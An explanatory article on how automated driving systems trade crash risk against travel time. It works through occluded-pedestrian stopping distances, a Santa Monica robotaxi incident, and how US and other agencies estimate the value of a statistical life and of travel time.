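# How an automated driving system should weigh crash risk against travel time

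## Why a driving system has to weigh crash risk against time

An automated driving system is the sensors, computers and software that do all the driving in a vehicle, with no person supervising. Like a human driver, it has to choose its speed, its distance from the car in front and when to pull out at a junction, and each choice trades a small chance of injury against a small amount of time. Governments have long put money values on both injury risk and travel time when deciding which roads to improve. Companies that run driverless cars now have to set the trade-off in advance, in the code for every car they operate.

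A driverless car can lower its crash risk by driving more slowly, but the trip then takes longer. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, for example, a child may be standing between two parked vans, where no sensor can see her. In analysing this problem in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) assumed that the car starts braking one second after the child appears and slows at 6.5 metres per second squared, the lower end of what ordinary cars manage. On those figures, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 29 metres from 50 km/h. If the child steps out 14 metres ahead, the slower car stops just short of her. The faster car covers almost all of that distance before it starts braking and hits her at close to full speed, which she is much less likely to survive. Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 adds 4.8 seconds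 to the trip for every 100 metres of street.

Thirty is still a gamble, because the child could step out at 5 metres instead of 14. For any distance s, the highest speed v from which the car can still stop is

v = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

where t is the reaction time and a the braking rate. As the car closes on the gap where the child might be, s shrinks and takes v with it. With 5 metres left the formula allows 14 km/h, and with one metre left it allows a little over 3 km/h, slower than a walk.

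Graubohm and colleagues then simulated a narrow 30 km/h street where the car had to pass three large recreational vehicles with 32.5 centimetres to spare. With no allowance for hidden pedestrians, the car covered the stretch in 16.8 seconds. With the formula above and a pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres per second, it took 29.1 seconds. With worst-case assumptions of very slow reactions, black ice and sprinting pedestrians, it took 76.0 seconds, and the lowest permitted speed was about 6 millimetres per second.

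The 29-second version still leaves some risk. Winter roads can cut braking to less than a sixth of the assumed rate, children run faster than 1.6 metres per second, and a person can run into the side of a car that has already stopped. A developer could avoid all risk only by leaving the car parked, so somebody has to choose how much risk a moving car may impose. Mobileye, a driving technology supplier quoted by Graubohm and colleagues, rejected the worst-case rule as "too defensive".

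### From habit to written rule

Human drivers weigh crash risk against travel time by habit. Even prudent ones do not usually slow to a crawl beside parked cars, and each answers individually for their speed if there is a crash. Graubohm and colleagues point out that developers of automated cars answer for the speed decisions of entire fleets. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, adds that programmers may fix those decisions years before a crash, and that any imbalance of risk in the code will later result in actual crashes. A driver who passes parked vans slightly too fast will probably never hit anyone, but a fleet that does so many millions of times may well hit someone. Fleets are already large enough for a single fault to matter. The robotaxi company Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several of its cars drove past ramp closures into construction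 sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

Something close to the parked-van case happened on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's defence that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at roughly 14. Those figures concern what happened once the child was in view. NHTSA also set out to examine whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution",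 which includes how fast it was going beforehand. Fast braking answers the charge of slow reactions, but not the objection that 17 miles per hour was too fast for that street at that time of day.

Better prediction would help with this but would not fully solve it. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a planned path with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision of severity 225 on the paper's scale. With the same forecast, the path's risk is 0.225 when averaged over all outcomes, 225 by the worst case, and zero by a measure that disregards the worst one outcome in a thousand. The paper concludes that no path is best until someone has chosen a measure of risk and an acceptable level of it.

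### The terms of the exchange

Economists start from *willingness to pay*, the most a person would give up for an improvement. If a commuter would pay a toll of at most $4 to save 12 minutes, the commuter's willingness to pay for those 12 minutes is $4. This is equivalent to $20 per hour, which is the commuter's *value of travel time* (VTT).

The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) applies the same idea to danger. It is the total amount a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 drivers would each pay $137 for a device that cuts their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, the group would pay $13.7 million and could expect one fewer death. Nobody knows which driver would be saved, and the sum is not the worth of any particular person. Goodall points out that the official US figure does not entitle anyone to pay the money and then kill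 somebody, and that most people would not use it to decide whether to rescue miners trapped underground.

Researchers can estimate these sums from people's answers to survey questions, such as which of two imaginary toll roads they would take (*stated preferences*), or from what people actually do (*revealed preferences*). The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) uses revealed preferences to value calmer streets. In guidance for grant applicants, USDOT (2024) values each 1 mph reduction in traffic speed at 10 cents per mile walked, based on studies of the routes that walkers chose in Boston and San Francisco.

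A driving system's *objective* is the quantity that developers build or train it to maximise. Engineers also call it a reward function or, with the sign reversed, a cost function. Goodall describes an example from a Google patent, in which a car is stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. The software adds up the penalties for edging into the next lane to see better. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing the information from the camera's present position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 per cent, which also gives 1. The magnitudes are only illustrative, but any working version would need some numbers in their place.

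An objective can contain a price for risk even if no one explicitly set a dollar value. The *implied price of risk* is the VSL at which a given driving choice, software setting or speed limit would be the best one. Suppose that creeping past the three recreational vehicles adds 12.3 seconds and lowers the chance of a death by one in a billion. For a single passenger whose time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs about 7 cents. A developer who makes the car creep therefore acts as if preventing one expected death were worth at least $68 million, and a developer who does not acts as if it were worth less. Public authorities make the same trade-off when they set speed limits, which implicitly weigh acceptable risk against the flow of traffic, according to *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

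### Everyday risk and crash dilemmas

Much of the public discussion of ethics in driverless cars has been about the trolley problem rather than the trade-off between crash risk and travel time. In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the driverless version, a child is in the road at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Someone dies either way, and accepting a delay would not prevent it.

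Goodall thinks trolley cases are useful for testing a crash-avoidance strategy at its extremes, but a poor guide to most driving. They offer two options where a real car would have many, such as swerving part of the way. They also treat outcomes as certain and assume that the car has perfect knowledge of its surroundings. A real system might estimate a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that the next lane is clear. Drivers almost never face a trolley case, but they choose a speed and a following distance on every trip.

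Everyday driving involves trading risk for time. The chance of harm is tiny, nobody can name the victim in advance, and avoiding the risk usually means a delay of a few seconds. The trade still raises a moral question, because the risk falls on particular groups of people. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that automated cars distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" do not avoid this. Goodall discusses a second patent, in which a car is in the middle lane of a motorway with a truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving away from the truck lowers the total expected harm. Over millions of miles, it would also give truck drivers slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, without any of them having agreed to it.

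A value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on what people will pay to remove a small risk, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death. It therefore offers some guidance on how a car should pass a van, but it is a poor guide to choosing between two people who are both about to die. Goodall suggests that any scheme based on a VSL should let the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

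### One expected death, in hours

Once risk and time are both priced in dollars, one can be converted into the other. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $13.7 million for analyses with a 2024 base year. At that value, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $13.70. The *Bridge Investment Program Benefit-Cost Analysis Tool*, a manual from the department's Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives the matching values of time in 2024 dollars. These values depend on the trip's purpose, and commuting counts as personal travel.

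| Purpose of trip | Value of one hour | A one-in-a-million risk of death equals | One expected death equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, local | $20.10 | 41 minutes | 682,000 hours (78 years) |
| Business | $34.60 | 24 minutes | 396,000 hours (45 years) |
| All purposes | $21.80 | 38 minutes | 628,000 hours (72 years) |

The all-purposes row, which assumes that about 12 per cent of travel is on business, is the natural choice for a fleet that carries everybody. By this convention, a software change breaks even if it saves passengers 628,000 hours in total and causes one additional expected death. The total is roughly a human lifespan, but this is a coincidence of the two dollar figures.

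USDOT has since published a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025. But its June 2026 slides, *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, still recommend 2024 as the base year and use $13.7 million and $21.80 an hour together, so the pair in the table is current. The ratio has been fairly steady. The official values that Goodall quoted in 2016, $9.4 million and $13.30 an hour, give about 707,000 hours.

The slides also give an example of *appraisal*, a government's comparison of the costs and benefits of a road scheme or rule. A proposed bridge would carry a road over a railway crossing where 1,000 cars a day wait two minutes each and where seven people have died in ten years. The time saved is worth $403,155 a year and the deaths avoided $9.59 million a year, so safety accounts for almost all of the benefit. The department applies the same values for time and for an avoided death to both rules and roads,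 and USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel.

By the US figures, the 12.3-second delay from creeping down the narrow street costs one passenger about 7.4 cents. Leaving aside injuries and the time of anyone stuck behind, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a death by more than about 1 in 184 million. It is hard to say whether it does. Graubohm and colleagues note that measuring the remaining risk would take data on how often people step out from behind parked vehicles in the area where the car operates.

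These figures follow the United States' convention, which sets the value of time as a percentage of hourly income. A country with different incomes or a different method would get a different number of hours.

Anyone who sets the speed past those vans has to answer three questions. The first is how to weigh risk against time. The figure of 628,000 hours is a starting point whose source is known, but people who object to putting any numerical value on a life would reject the whole calculation.

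The passenger saves the seconds but the child runs most of the risk, which raises the question of whose preferences should count. Harm that falls on people other than the one choosing is called an *external cost*. USDOT cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of crash costs are external for ordinary cars overall, but the share must be far higher beside a row of parked vans. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that a car which balances the risks of all road users reduces the total risk in traffic the most, though it runs slightly more risk itself.

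At present, developers largely decide how to weigh crash risk against travel time, within posted speed limits and some general regulation. Graubohm and colleagues, who are engineers themselves, say that developers should not decide alone in which critical situations a car may fail to avoid a collision.

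## How a small risk of death is priced

The exchange rate of 628,000 hours per expected death depends on USDOT's VSL of $13.7 million, which is based on the extra pay American workers receive for dangerous jobs. Economists have also estimated VSLs from what people pay for safer products and from surveys about what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. These estimates differ widely, and each additional $1 million in the VSL adds about 46,000 hours to the exchange rate.

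### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

Government analysts in the 1960s and 1970s valued a death at the victim's expected future earnings, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016). By that method, a medical advance that extended lives from 70 to 80 would be worth almost nothing, because few people that age earn a wage. The method also left out people's own wish to stay alive.

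In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the American economist Thomas Schelling asked what people would pay to lower their own risk of death, and saw no reason why the amount should match their future earnings. Banzhaf (2014) writes in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* that Schelling hoped to avoid the "moral thicket" of valuing lives by valuing risks instead, but that later policy debates showed he had only added to the moral difficulties.

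The US military faced this problem before Schelling named it. The blog Conversable Economist, in *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014), describes an early estimate of an implied price of risk, made by an economist named Carlson for ejection seats. The Air Force expected to spend $80 million designing a system that would save one to three lives a year. After allowing for cost overruns and upkeep, Carlson concluded that the Air Force was valuing a pilot's life at no less than $1.17 million to $9.0 million.

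Other economists worked out the mathematics. Jacques Drèze published a formula in French in 1962, and Michael Jones-Lee developed a similar one in English in 1974.

### The formula

Suppose a woman has wealth w and will survive the year with probability p. Let U(w) be the utility she gets from her wealth if she lives, and D(w) the utility of leaving it to others if she dies. Her expected utility is

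pU(w) + (1 − p)D(w)

Someone now offers to raise her chance of survival by a tiny amount, dp, for a payment of dw. The extra safety raises her expected utility by (U − D) × dp. The payment lowers it by [pU′ + (1 − p)D′] × dw, where U′ and D′ are the utility of one more dollar if she lives and if she dies. The most she will pay is the amount at which the gain and the loss are equal. Rearranging for dw/dp gives

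VSL = [U(w) − D(w)] / [pU′(w) + (1 − p)D′(w)]

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which a person exchanges wealth for survival probability. It equals how much better it is for her to be alive than dead, divided by the average value to her of an extra dollar across the two outcomes.

VSL rises with wealth for two reasons. A richer person usually has more to lose by dying, because a dollar does her more good alive than as a bequest. She also misses each dollar less. Suppose, for example, that she doesn't care about bequests, so D is zero, and that U(w) is w to the power 0.1. The formula then reduces to 10w/p. With near-certain survival, her VSL is about $10 million if her wealth is $1 million, and about $20 million if her wealth is $2 million.

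VSL also rises as survival becomes less likely. If the same woman had only a 50 per cent chance of living, her VSL would be $20 million instead of $10 million, because she would be less likely to live to spend the money. *Willingness to Pay* illustrates this effect with Russian roulette. A rational player should pay more to remove one of four bullets from a six-chamber gun than to remove the only bullet, but people value the first change less.

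The formula holds only for small changes in risk. In the example, the woman would pay about $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk, which matches a VSL of $10 million. To remove a one-in-ten risk, she would pay about $651,000, or only $6.5 million per expected death, because the payment uses up most of her wealth.

### Pay for dangerous jobs

To estimate a VSL from wages, researchers collect data on individual workers' pay, education, experience and type of work. They then match each worker with the death rate in that worker's industry or occupation and fit an equation. Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, gives the standard form:

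hourly wage = β₀ + β₁ × fatality rate + β₂ × other characteristics + error

The coefficient β₁ is the extra hourly pay that goes with extra risk. If workers earn 50 cents an hour more for each additional annual death per 10,000 workers, each earns $1,000 more over a 2,000-hour year. The 10,000 workers together receive $10 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. Most researchers use the logarithm of the wage, which makes β₁ roughly a percentage, and multiply it by the average wage to convert it to dollars.

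The method needs good data on deaths. American researchers now use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which counts every death at work and classifies it by both industry and occupation. Even so, workers may not know the risks they run, and the data leave out retired people and children.

A harder problem is that dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in ways researchers cannot see. If dangerous work is also dirty or unpleasant, part of the extra pay compensates for that, and the VSL comes out too high. If highly skilled workers use their bargaining power to get both safer jobs and better pay, the VSL comes out too low. Researchers can reduce the problem by controlling for non-fatal injuries or by following the same people as they change jobs, but the estimates still depend heavily on the model. *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, part of a 2025 OECD review, describes an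 Australian study that followed workers over time and produced VSLs from 9.7 million to 34.9 million Australian dollars, depending on the specification.

The official US figure involved similar choices. The US Department of Transportation found 15 wage studies that used the census of deaths, kept nine, and averaged their estimates to get $9.14 million in 2012 dollars. Three of the other six gave no figure for workers in general. The department rejected two more because it considered their estimates of $21.65 million and $36.17 million implausibly high, and the last because it measured risk by occupation alone. Including these last three would have raised the average to about $12.4 million. The department updates its average each year for changes in prices and incomes, which brought it to $13.7 million for 2024.

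### Safer products and cars

Consumers also reveal a price for risk when they buy smoke detectors, helmets or safer cars. Researchers divide the product's price by an estimate of how much it reduces the chance of death. If a $50 helmet lowers a cyclist's risk by one in 100,000, a cyclist who buys it only for safety has a VSL of at least $5 million, and possibly more, since the cyclist might have been willing to pay $200. Helmets also differ in style and comfort, so a purchase may not reflect safety alone.

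Car purchases are more informative, because buyers can choose among many levels of safety at different prices. But researchers have to separate the price of safety from the price of size, comfort and power. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* cites a 2018 study of American car purchases in which the VSL ranged from $1.9 million to $19.2 million depending on the buyer's age, and was highest in middle age.

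Housing data give much lower figures. The OECD review describes a study of older Americans who could move to places with lower death rates. A 67-year-old could cut their annual risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for less than $3,453, which implies a price below $3.5 million per expected death avoided. For an 87-year-old, the price was below $630,000. These figures may reflect how few buyers notice local death rates more than what buyers would pay to stay alive.

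Putting on a seat belt costs no money, so researchers who estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from seat-belt use have to assign a monetary value to the seconds and discomfort involved. The resulting VSL therefore already contains a value of time, as does one estimated from drivers' choice of speed. Converting either figure back into hours partly recovers the value of time that the researchers assumed.

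### Asking people what they would pay

In a *contingent valuation* survey, researchers describe a measure that would reduce the risk of death and ask people what they would pay for it. They may ask for an amount, show a card with a list of amounts, or name a price and ask for a yes or no. To make a risk of one in 10,000 easier to picture, they may ask people to imagine a city of 10,000 inhabitants with one fewer death a year.

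In an invented example of the yes-or-no version, researchers offer four groups of drivers a device that lowers each driver's annual risk of death by one in 10,000, and quote each group a different price.

| Annual price | Share who would buy |
|---|---|
| $200 | 80% |
| $600 | 50% |
| $1,000 | 30% |
| $2,000 | 10% |

Half of the drivers would pay $600, so the median willingness to pay is $600. Multiplying this by 10,000 gives a VSL of $6 million. The researchers can estimate the mean by assuming that people who would pay one price but not the next would pay the midpoint. The 20 per cent who refuse to pay $200 would then pay $100 on average, the next 30 per cent would pay $400, and so on. If the top 10 per cent would pay exactly $2,000, the mean is $800 and the VSL is $8 million.

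But nobody asked the top group about higher prices. If those drivers would pay $5,000 on average, the VSL is $11 million. Medians avoid this problem but give lower figures, as Newbold, Dockins and colleagues found when they pooled American surveys in *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses* (2025).

A *discrete-choice experiment* asks people to choose between options that differ in several ways at once. For roads, the options might be two routes with different tolls, journey times and numbers of deaths a year. Researchers vary the figures from question to question and find the weights that best predict the answers. Suppose the weights turn out as follows:

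score of a route = −0.30 × toll in dollars − 0.10 × minutes − 0.48 × deaths per year

One fewer death a year is then worth 0.48/0.30, or $1.60 per trip. If the road carries 5 million trips a year with one person in each car, those people would together pay $8 million to prevent one expected death, which is the VSL. A minute is worth 0.10/0.30, or 33 cents, which makes the VTT $20 an hour. The same answers also give the exchange rate between deaths and time directly. Each driver would accept 0.48/0.10, or 4.8, more minutes per trip to prevent one death a year, which adds up to 400,000 hours over the 5 million trips.

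This makes route surveys attractive for deciding how fast a car should drive. But people may simplify a difficult choice by always picking the route with the fewest deaths or the lowest toll charge, and the weights then reflect that shortcut. Drivers who think they are better than average may also disregard the deaths on a road because they expect them to happen to other people.

### Problems with survey answers

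Someone who would pay $500 to remove a risk of one in 10,000 should pay almost $1,500 to remove a risk of three in 10,000, but many people give nearly the same answer to both questions. If the second answer is $600, the VSL falls from $5 million to $2 million, so the researcher's choice of risk size in effect determines the VSL. OECD reviewers compared surveys from many countries and found clearly lower VSLs in those that asked about larger risk reductions.

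Better surveys use diagrams to explain the risk, and check whether people will pay more for a larger reduction. Researchers in Kuwait, for example, tested whether people would pay about three times as much to reduce the risk by three in 10,000 as by one in 10,000. Their estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) were still $18 million to $32 million, two to three times the values used in the United States. They attributed the difference mainly to Kuwaitis' higher net incomes.

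Insensitivity to the size of a risk change matters for driving because a single manoeuvre changes risk so little. According to the OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, the median risk change in recent contingent valuation surveys was 1.5 in 10,000 a year. Driving slowly past a row of parked vans might change the risk by one in a billion. But a car makes such choices all year, so researchers can reasonably ask about the yearly total instead. The US Department of Transportation's example of a small risk is a one-in-10,000 annual chance of dying in a car crash, which is close to the size of the risk changes in the surveys.

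People may also say they would pay more than they actually would. Economists call this *hypothetical bias*, and the OECD reviewers consider it the main limitation of surveys. It should make survey VSLs higher than those from real behaviour, but the evidence is mixed. A Canadian review found that survey VSLs were about twice as high. In the OECD data for 2009 onwards, the averages were close, at $7.3 million for surveys and $6.5 million for behaviour. Among older studies, behaviour gave the higher average, at $12.9 million against $6.8 million for surveys. These comparisons do not rule out hypothetical bias, because the wage studies also have errors and the two kinds of study often cover different countries.

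People also usually demand more money to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. Theory predicts a large gap only for large risks. The woman in the earlier example would pay $651,000 to remove a one-in-ten risk, but would need about $1.87 million to accept one. For a risk of one in 10,000, the two sums would differ by about a dollar. Larger gaps for small risks suggest that people dislike losing safety more than they like gaining it. The value placed on safety could therefore depend on which question is asked. On a residential street, parents might pay little to slow traffic but demand a lot to let it speed up. Official VSLs are based on willingness to pay, which gives the lower figure.

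### Publication bias and the pooled estimates

*What Determines the Value of Life?* (Mrozek and Taylor, 2001) reported that individual wage studies had produced VSLs from under $100,000 to over $25 million. Economists have therefore tried to pool the results of many studies in meta-analyses.

Pooling does not help if the published studies are a biased selection. A small study with a negative VSL may go unpublished, while an equally small one with a high VSL gets published. Among published studies, the imprecise ones will then have higher VSLs on average than the precise ones. To correct for this, researchers estimate how VSL varies with the standard error, the usual measure of imprecision, and calculate the VSL expected from a perfectly precise study.

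Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles made the first such correction in 2012. It used 39 wage studies and lowered the average VSL by 70 to 80 per cent, to about $1.1 million. Viscusi replied that they had used only one "best" estimate from each study. Authors may prefer an estimate that agrees with earlier work, which adds a second bias. He got a corrected VSL of $8.1 million using all 1,025 estimates from 68 studies, but $3.5 million using only the best estimate from each study.

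Viscusi's argument explains why the two results differ, but the larger sample isn't neutral either, because it gives more weight to studies that report many estimates. He also has a stake in the answer, since he co-wrote six of the nine studies behind the official US figure and sat on the expert panel that advised the department to rely on wage studies of that kind. His strongest evidence comes from *The Role of Publication Selection Bias* (2014), which found little bias in studies using the census of deaths at work, and the effect was not statistically significant.

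Surveys do worse when tested for publication bias. Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates*, attributed about 90 per cent of the average published survey VSL to this bias. They recommended that other countries use American wage studies, adjusted for income, instead of their own surveys.

The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* declines to make any correction. It points out that many surveys rule out negative answers by design, which can produce the same lopsided pattern even if every study is published. The reviewers also knew of no government guidance that corrects its VSL in this way. These are good reasons to doubt the 90 per cent figure, but they do not show that the bias is zero.

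| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Studies | Estimates | Average VSL | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi, all estimates | Wages | 68 | 1,025 | $12.0m | $8.1m |
| Viscusi, one per study | Wages | 68 | 68 | $12.2m | $3.5m |
| Masterman and Viscusi | Surveys | 85 | 1,148 | About ten times the corrected figure | $1.0m at most |
| Newbold and colleagues | US wages and surveys | 19 | 113 | $7.9m | $6.1m |
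| OECD, member countries | All methods | 108 | 1,928 | $7.1m | None made |

Viscusi's figures are in 2015 dollars, the OECD's are in 2022 dollars, and the other two sets are in 2020 dollars. The row for Newbold and colleagues weights wages and surveys equally, and other versions of their calculation gave different results. Overall, they suggested a central value of about $8 million and a range of $6 million to $10 million for US policy. Adjusted for inflation of about 21 per cent, the range is roughly $7.3 million to $12.1 million in 2024 dollars, or 330,000 to 560,000 hours of travel per expected death. USDOT's $13.7 million, which also allows for rising incomes, is above that range.

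That range is a better guide to American preferences than any single study, but its lower end depends on how much weight one gives to publication bias. If the true VSL were $1 million, the exchange rate would be only 46,000 hours of travel time per death, and the case for driving slowly would be much weaker.

### Injuries

Most people hurt in crashes survive, so a driving system that counted only deaths would underestimate the harm it causes. Willingness-to-pay studies do not cover the full range of injuries. The US Department of Transportation therefore values a person's injuries as a fraction of the value of a statistical life (VSL), based on how severe the worst injury is.

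| Severity | Fraction of a VSL | Value at a VSL of $13.7m |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $41,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $644,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.44m |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.64m |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.12m |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $13.7m |

The fractions come from *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which count a year in perfect health as 1 and a year with a disability as less. Researchers estimate how much of a victim's remaining healthy life each kind of injury takes away, giving somewhat less weight to later years. A serious injury takes away slightly more than a tenth of that remaining healthy life, so preventing ten serious injuries is worth slightly more than preventing one death.

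Suppose that for each death, a fleet's crashes also cause 100 minor, 10 moderate and 3 serious injuries. The injuries add up to 0.30 + 0.47 + 0.315, or 1.085 VSLs, which is slightly more than half of the total harm. A software change that causes one more death and these injuries would then have to save about 1.3 million hours to break even, instead of 628,000.

The method takes the price of a death from workers' wages, and the fraction of that price assigned to each injury from health researchers' ratings of disability. Someone might pay more or less to avoid a brain injury than its fraction implies. For this reason, the department tells its analysts to report deaths and injuries separately. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the value of a QALY alongside the VSL, so that both would come from people's own preferences.

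### Risk on the road and risk at work

The US figure is based on wages but is applied to deaths on the road. In *The Value of a Statistical Life for Transportation Regulations*, Viscusi and Gentry (2015) tested whether this is appropriate by separating workers' deaths in transport from other deaths at work. The VSLs did not differ significantly, and they concluded that wage-based values are suitable for transport rules. But their data covered only people at work, who had at least some choice about taking the job, while a pedestrian hit by a car on the way home had no such choice.

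The OECD reviewers' broader but less precise comparison found no significant difference between transport and job risks in any of their models. In one model, the VSL could plausibly have been anything from $4.8 million lower to $1.6 million higher for transport than for job risks. A 2024 review of Chinese surveys did find a difference, and recommended $0.4 million for transport deaths and $2.8 million for other health risks. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* nevertheless advises against adjusting for the type of risk, because the evidence is too inconsistent.

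People may care more about risks they cannot control, such as a passenger's risk in a driverless car. The OECD reviewers list control among the factors that can affect a VSL, but found that the evidence on most of these factors varied with the setting. There is more evidence about children. Parents have valued reducing a child's risk up to 4.66 times as highly as reducing their own, and in 2012 the OECD recommended using a VSL for children 1.5 to 2 times the adult figure. It now recommends the same value at every age, because estimates of the difference are too uncertain. Under that advice, a car passing parked vans would assign the same value to a risk to a hidden child as to an equal risk to its adult passenger.

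## How travel time is priced

The exchange rate of 628,000 hours per expected death also depends on USDOT's value of travel time (VTT), $21.80 an hour. If an hour were worth half as much, one expected death would equal 1.26 million hours, and a faster driving style would have to save twice as much time to justify the same added risk. The VTT varies with the reason for the trip, its length, and what the traveller can do on the way.

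### What an hour is worth

In the simplest form of economist Gary Becker's influential 1965 theory of time use, people divide their time between work, leisure and travel, and can work as many hours as they like. An hour saved from travel is then worth the after-tax wage, because they could spend it working. But *Valuation of Travel Time* (Small, 2012) reports that commuters typically value an hour at only about half their gross wage.

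In 1971 DeSerpa extended the theory by allowing people to like or dislike the time they spend on each activity. Small gives the result as

VTT = μ/λ − Uₜ/λ = w + (Uᵥ − Uₜ)/λ

Here w is the after-tax wage, and μ is the utility of having one more hour in the day. Uₜ and Uᵥ are the direct utilities of an extra hour spent travelling and an extra hour spent working, and each is negative if the person dislikes that activity. Dividing by λ, the utility of one more dollar, converts these utilities into dollars. μ/λ is the dollar value of having the hour for other uses, and −Uₜ/λ is the dollar value of being spared the travelling itself.

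Suppose a nurse earns $30 an hour after tax. She finds an hour of work as unpleasant as losing $12, and an hour of driving as unpleasant as losing $2. A spare hour is worth $18 to her, which is the $30 she could earn minus $12 for the unpleasantness of the work. Saving an hour of driving also spares her the $2 of unpleasantness, so her value of travel time (VTT) is $20. If someone else drove and she enjoyed an hour's ride as much as a gift of $6, her VTT would drop to $18 minus $6, or $12.

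The value of travel time (VTT) can even reach zero. Small cites a 1985 model by Ben-Akiva and Lerman in which workers did not seem to care about shortening the first 20 minutes of their commute, perhaps because they liked having some time between home and office. Fixed working hours also raise VTT for people who have to work more than they want, because they are short of time, and lower it for people who cannot get enough work.

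### From choices to a value

Researchers cannot observe these utilities, so they infer the VTT from choices between time and money. Suppose a free road takes 35 minutes and a toll road takes 20. Each route gets a score:

score = −c × toll in dollars − t × minutes

In the widely used *logit* model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the toll road equals the difference between the two scores. The toll road saves 15 minutes, so

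ln(odds) = 15t − c × toll

If 57.4 per cent of drivers take the toll road when it costs $4, and 42.6 per cent when it costs $6, the logarithms of the odds are about 0.3 and −0.3. Solving the two equations gives c = 0.30 and t = 0.10. The VTT is t/c, or about 33 cents a minute, which is $20 an hour. The model predicts an even split at a toll of $5, and paying $5 to save 15 minutes also works out to $20 an hour.

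Real toll roads also tend to be smoother and more predictable than free ones. Unless researchers add those features to the score, the time coefficient also includes their value. Most national studies avoid this by using hypothetical trips that differ only in the ways the researchers choose.

### Two national studies

The UK's official values of travel time come from a survey of 8,623 travellers in late 2014, described in *New appraisal values of travel time saving and reliability in Great Britain* (Batley, Bates and colleagues, 2017). Interviewers recruited most of them during their journeys, at places such as stations and motorway service areas. Most respondents described a recent trip and then made 15 choices between variations on it. In the first five, they chose between a faster, more expensive trip and a slower, cheaper one. In another five, each option had a range of possible journey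 times. For drivers, the remaining five split the journey into free-flowing, light and heavy traffic.

The researchers fitted a model to the answers and applied it to trips in the National Travel Survey. They gave longer trips more weight because a long trip is more likely to use any particular stretch of improved road. Norway ran a similar survey in 2018 and 2019. *Updating the Value of Travel Time* (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025) reviews it along with several others.

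| Length of trip | Commuting | Leisure and other personal | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, under 20 miles | £8.27 | £3.62 | £8.31 |
| UK, 20 to 100 miles | £12.15 | £6.49 | £16.05 |
| UK, 100 miles or more | £12.15 | £9.27 | £28.62 |
| Norway, under 70 km | 93 kroner | 77 kroner | 512 kroner |
| Norway, 70 to 200 km | 232 kroner | 130 kroner | 524 kroner |
| Norway, over 200 km | 316 kroner | 187 kroner | 631 kroner |

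All the figures are per hour. The UK figures are in 2014 prices and cover all motorised travel, while the Norwegian ones are in 2018 prices and cover car drivers. In both countries an hour is generally worth more on longer trips. The researchers held income constant in the UK's commuting and leisure figures, so richer people making longer journeys does not explain the pattern there. Small suggests that long trips become more tiresome as they go on, and that people with many commitments have less time to spare for them.

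Most city taxi trips would fall in the shortest UK band, where a commuter's hour is worth more than twice a leisure traveller's. The same delay therefore costs more when the passenger is commuting.

The value of travel time also depends heavily on traffic. Commuters in the UK survey valued an hour in heavy traffic at 2.66 times an hour on a free-flowing road, and people on leisure trips valued it at almost four times. Free-flowing time was worth only about half the headline value. A higher cruising speed on an open road mostly saves free-flowing time, so the headline VTT may exaggerate the benefit. But Batley and colleagues treat the ratios as only indicative, because the traffic levels in the survey were hard to match to real roads.

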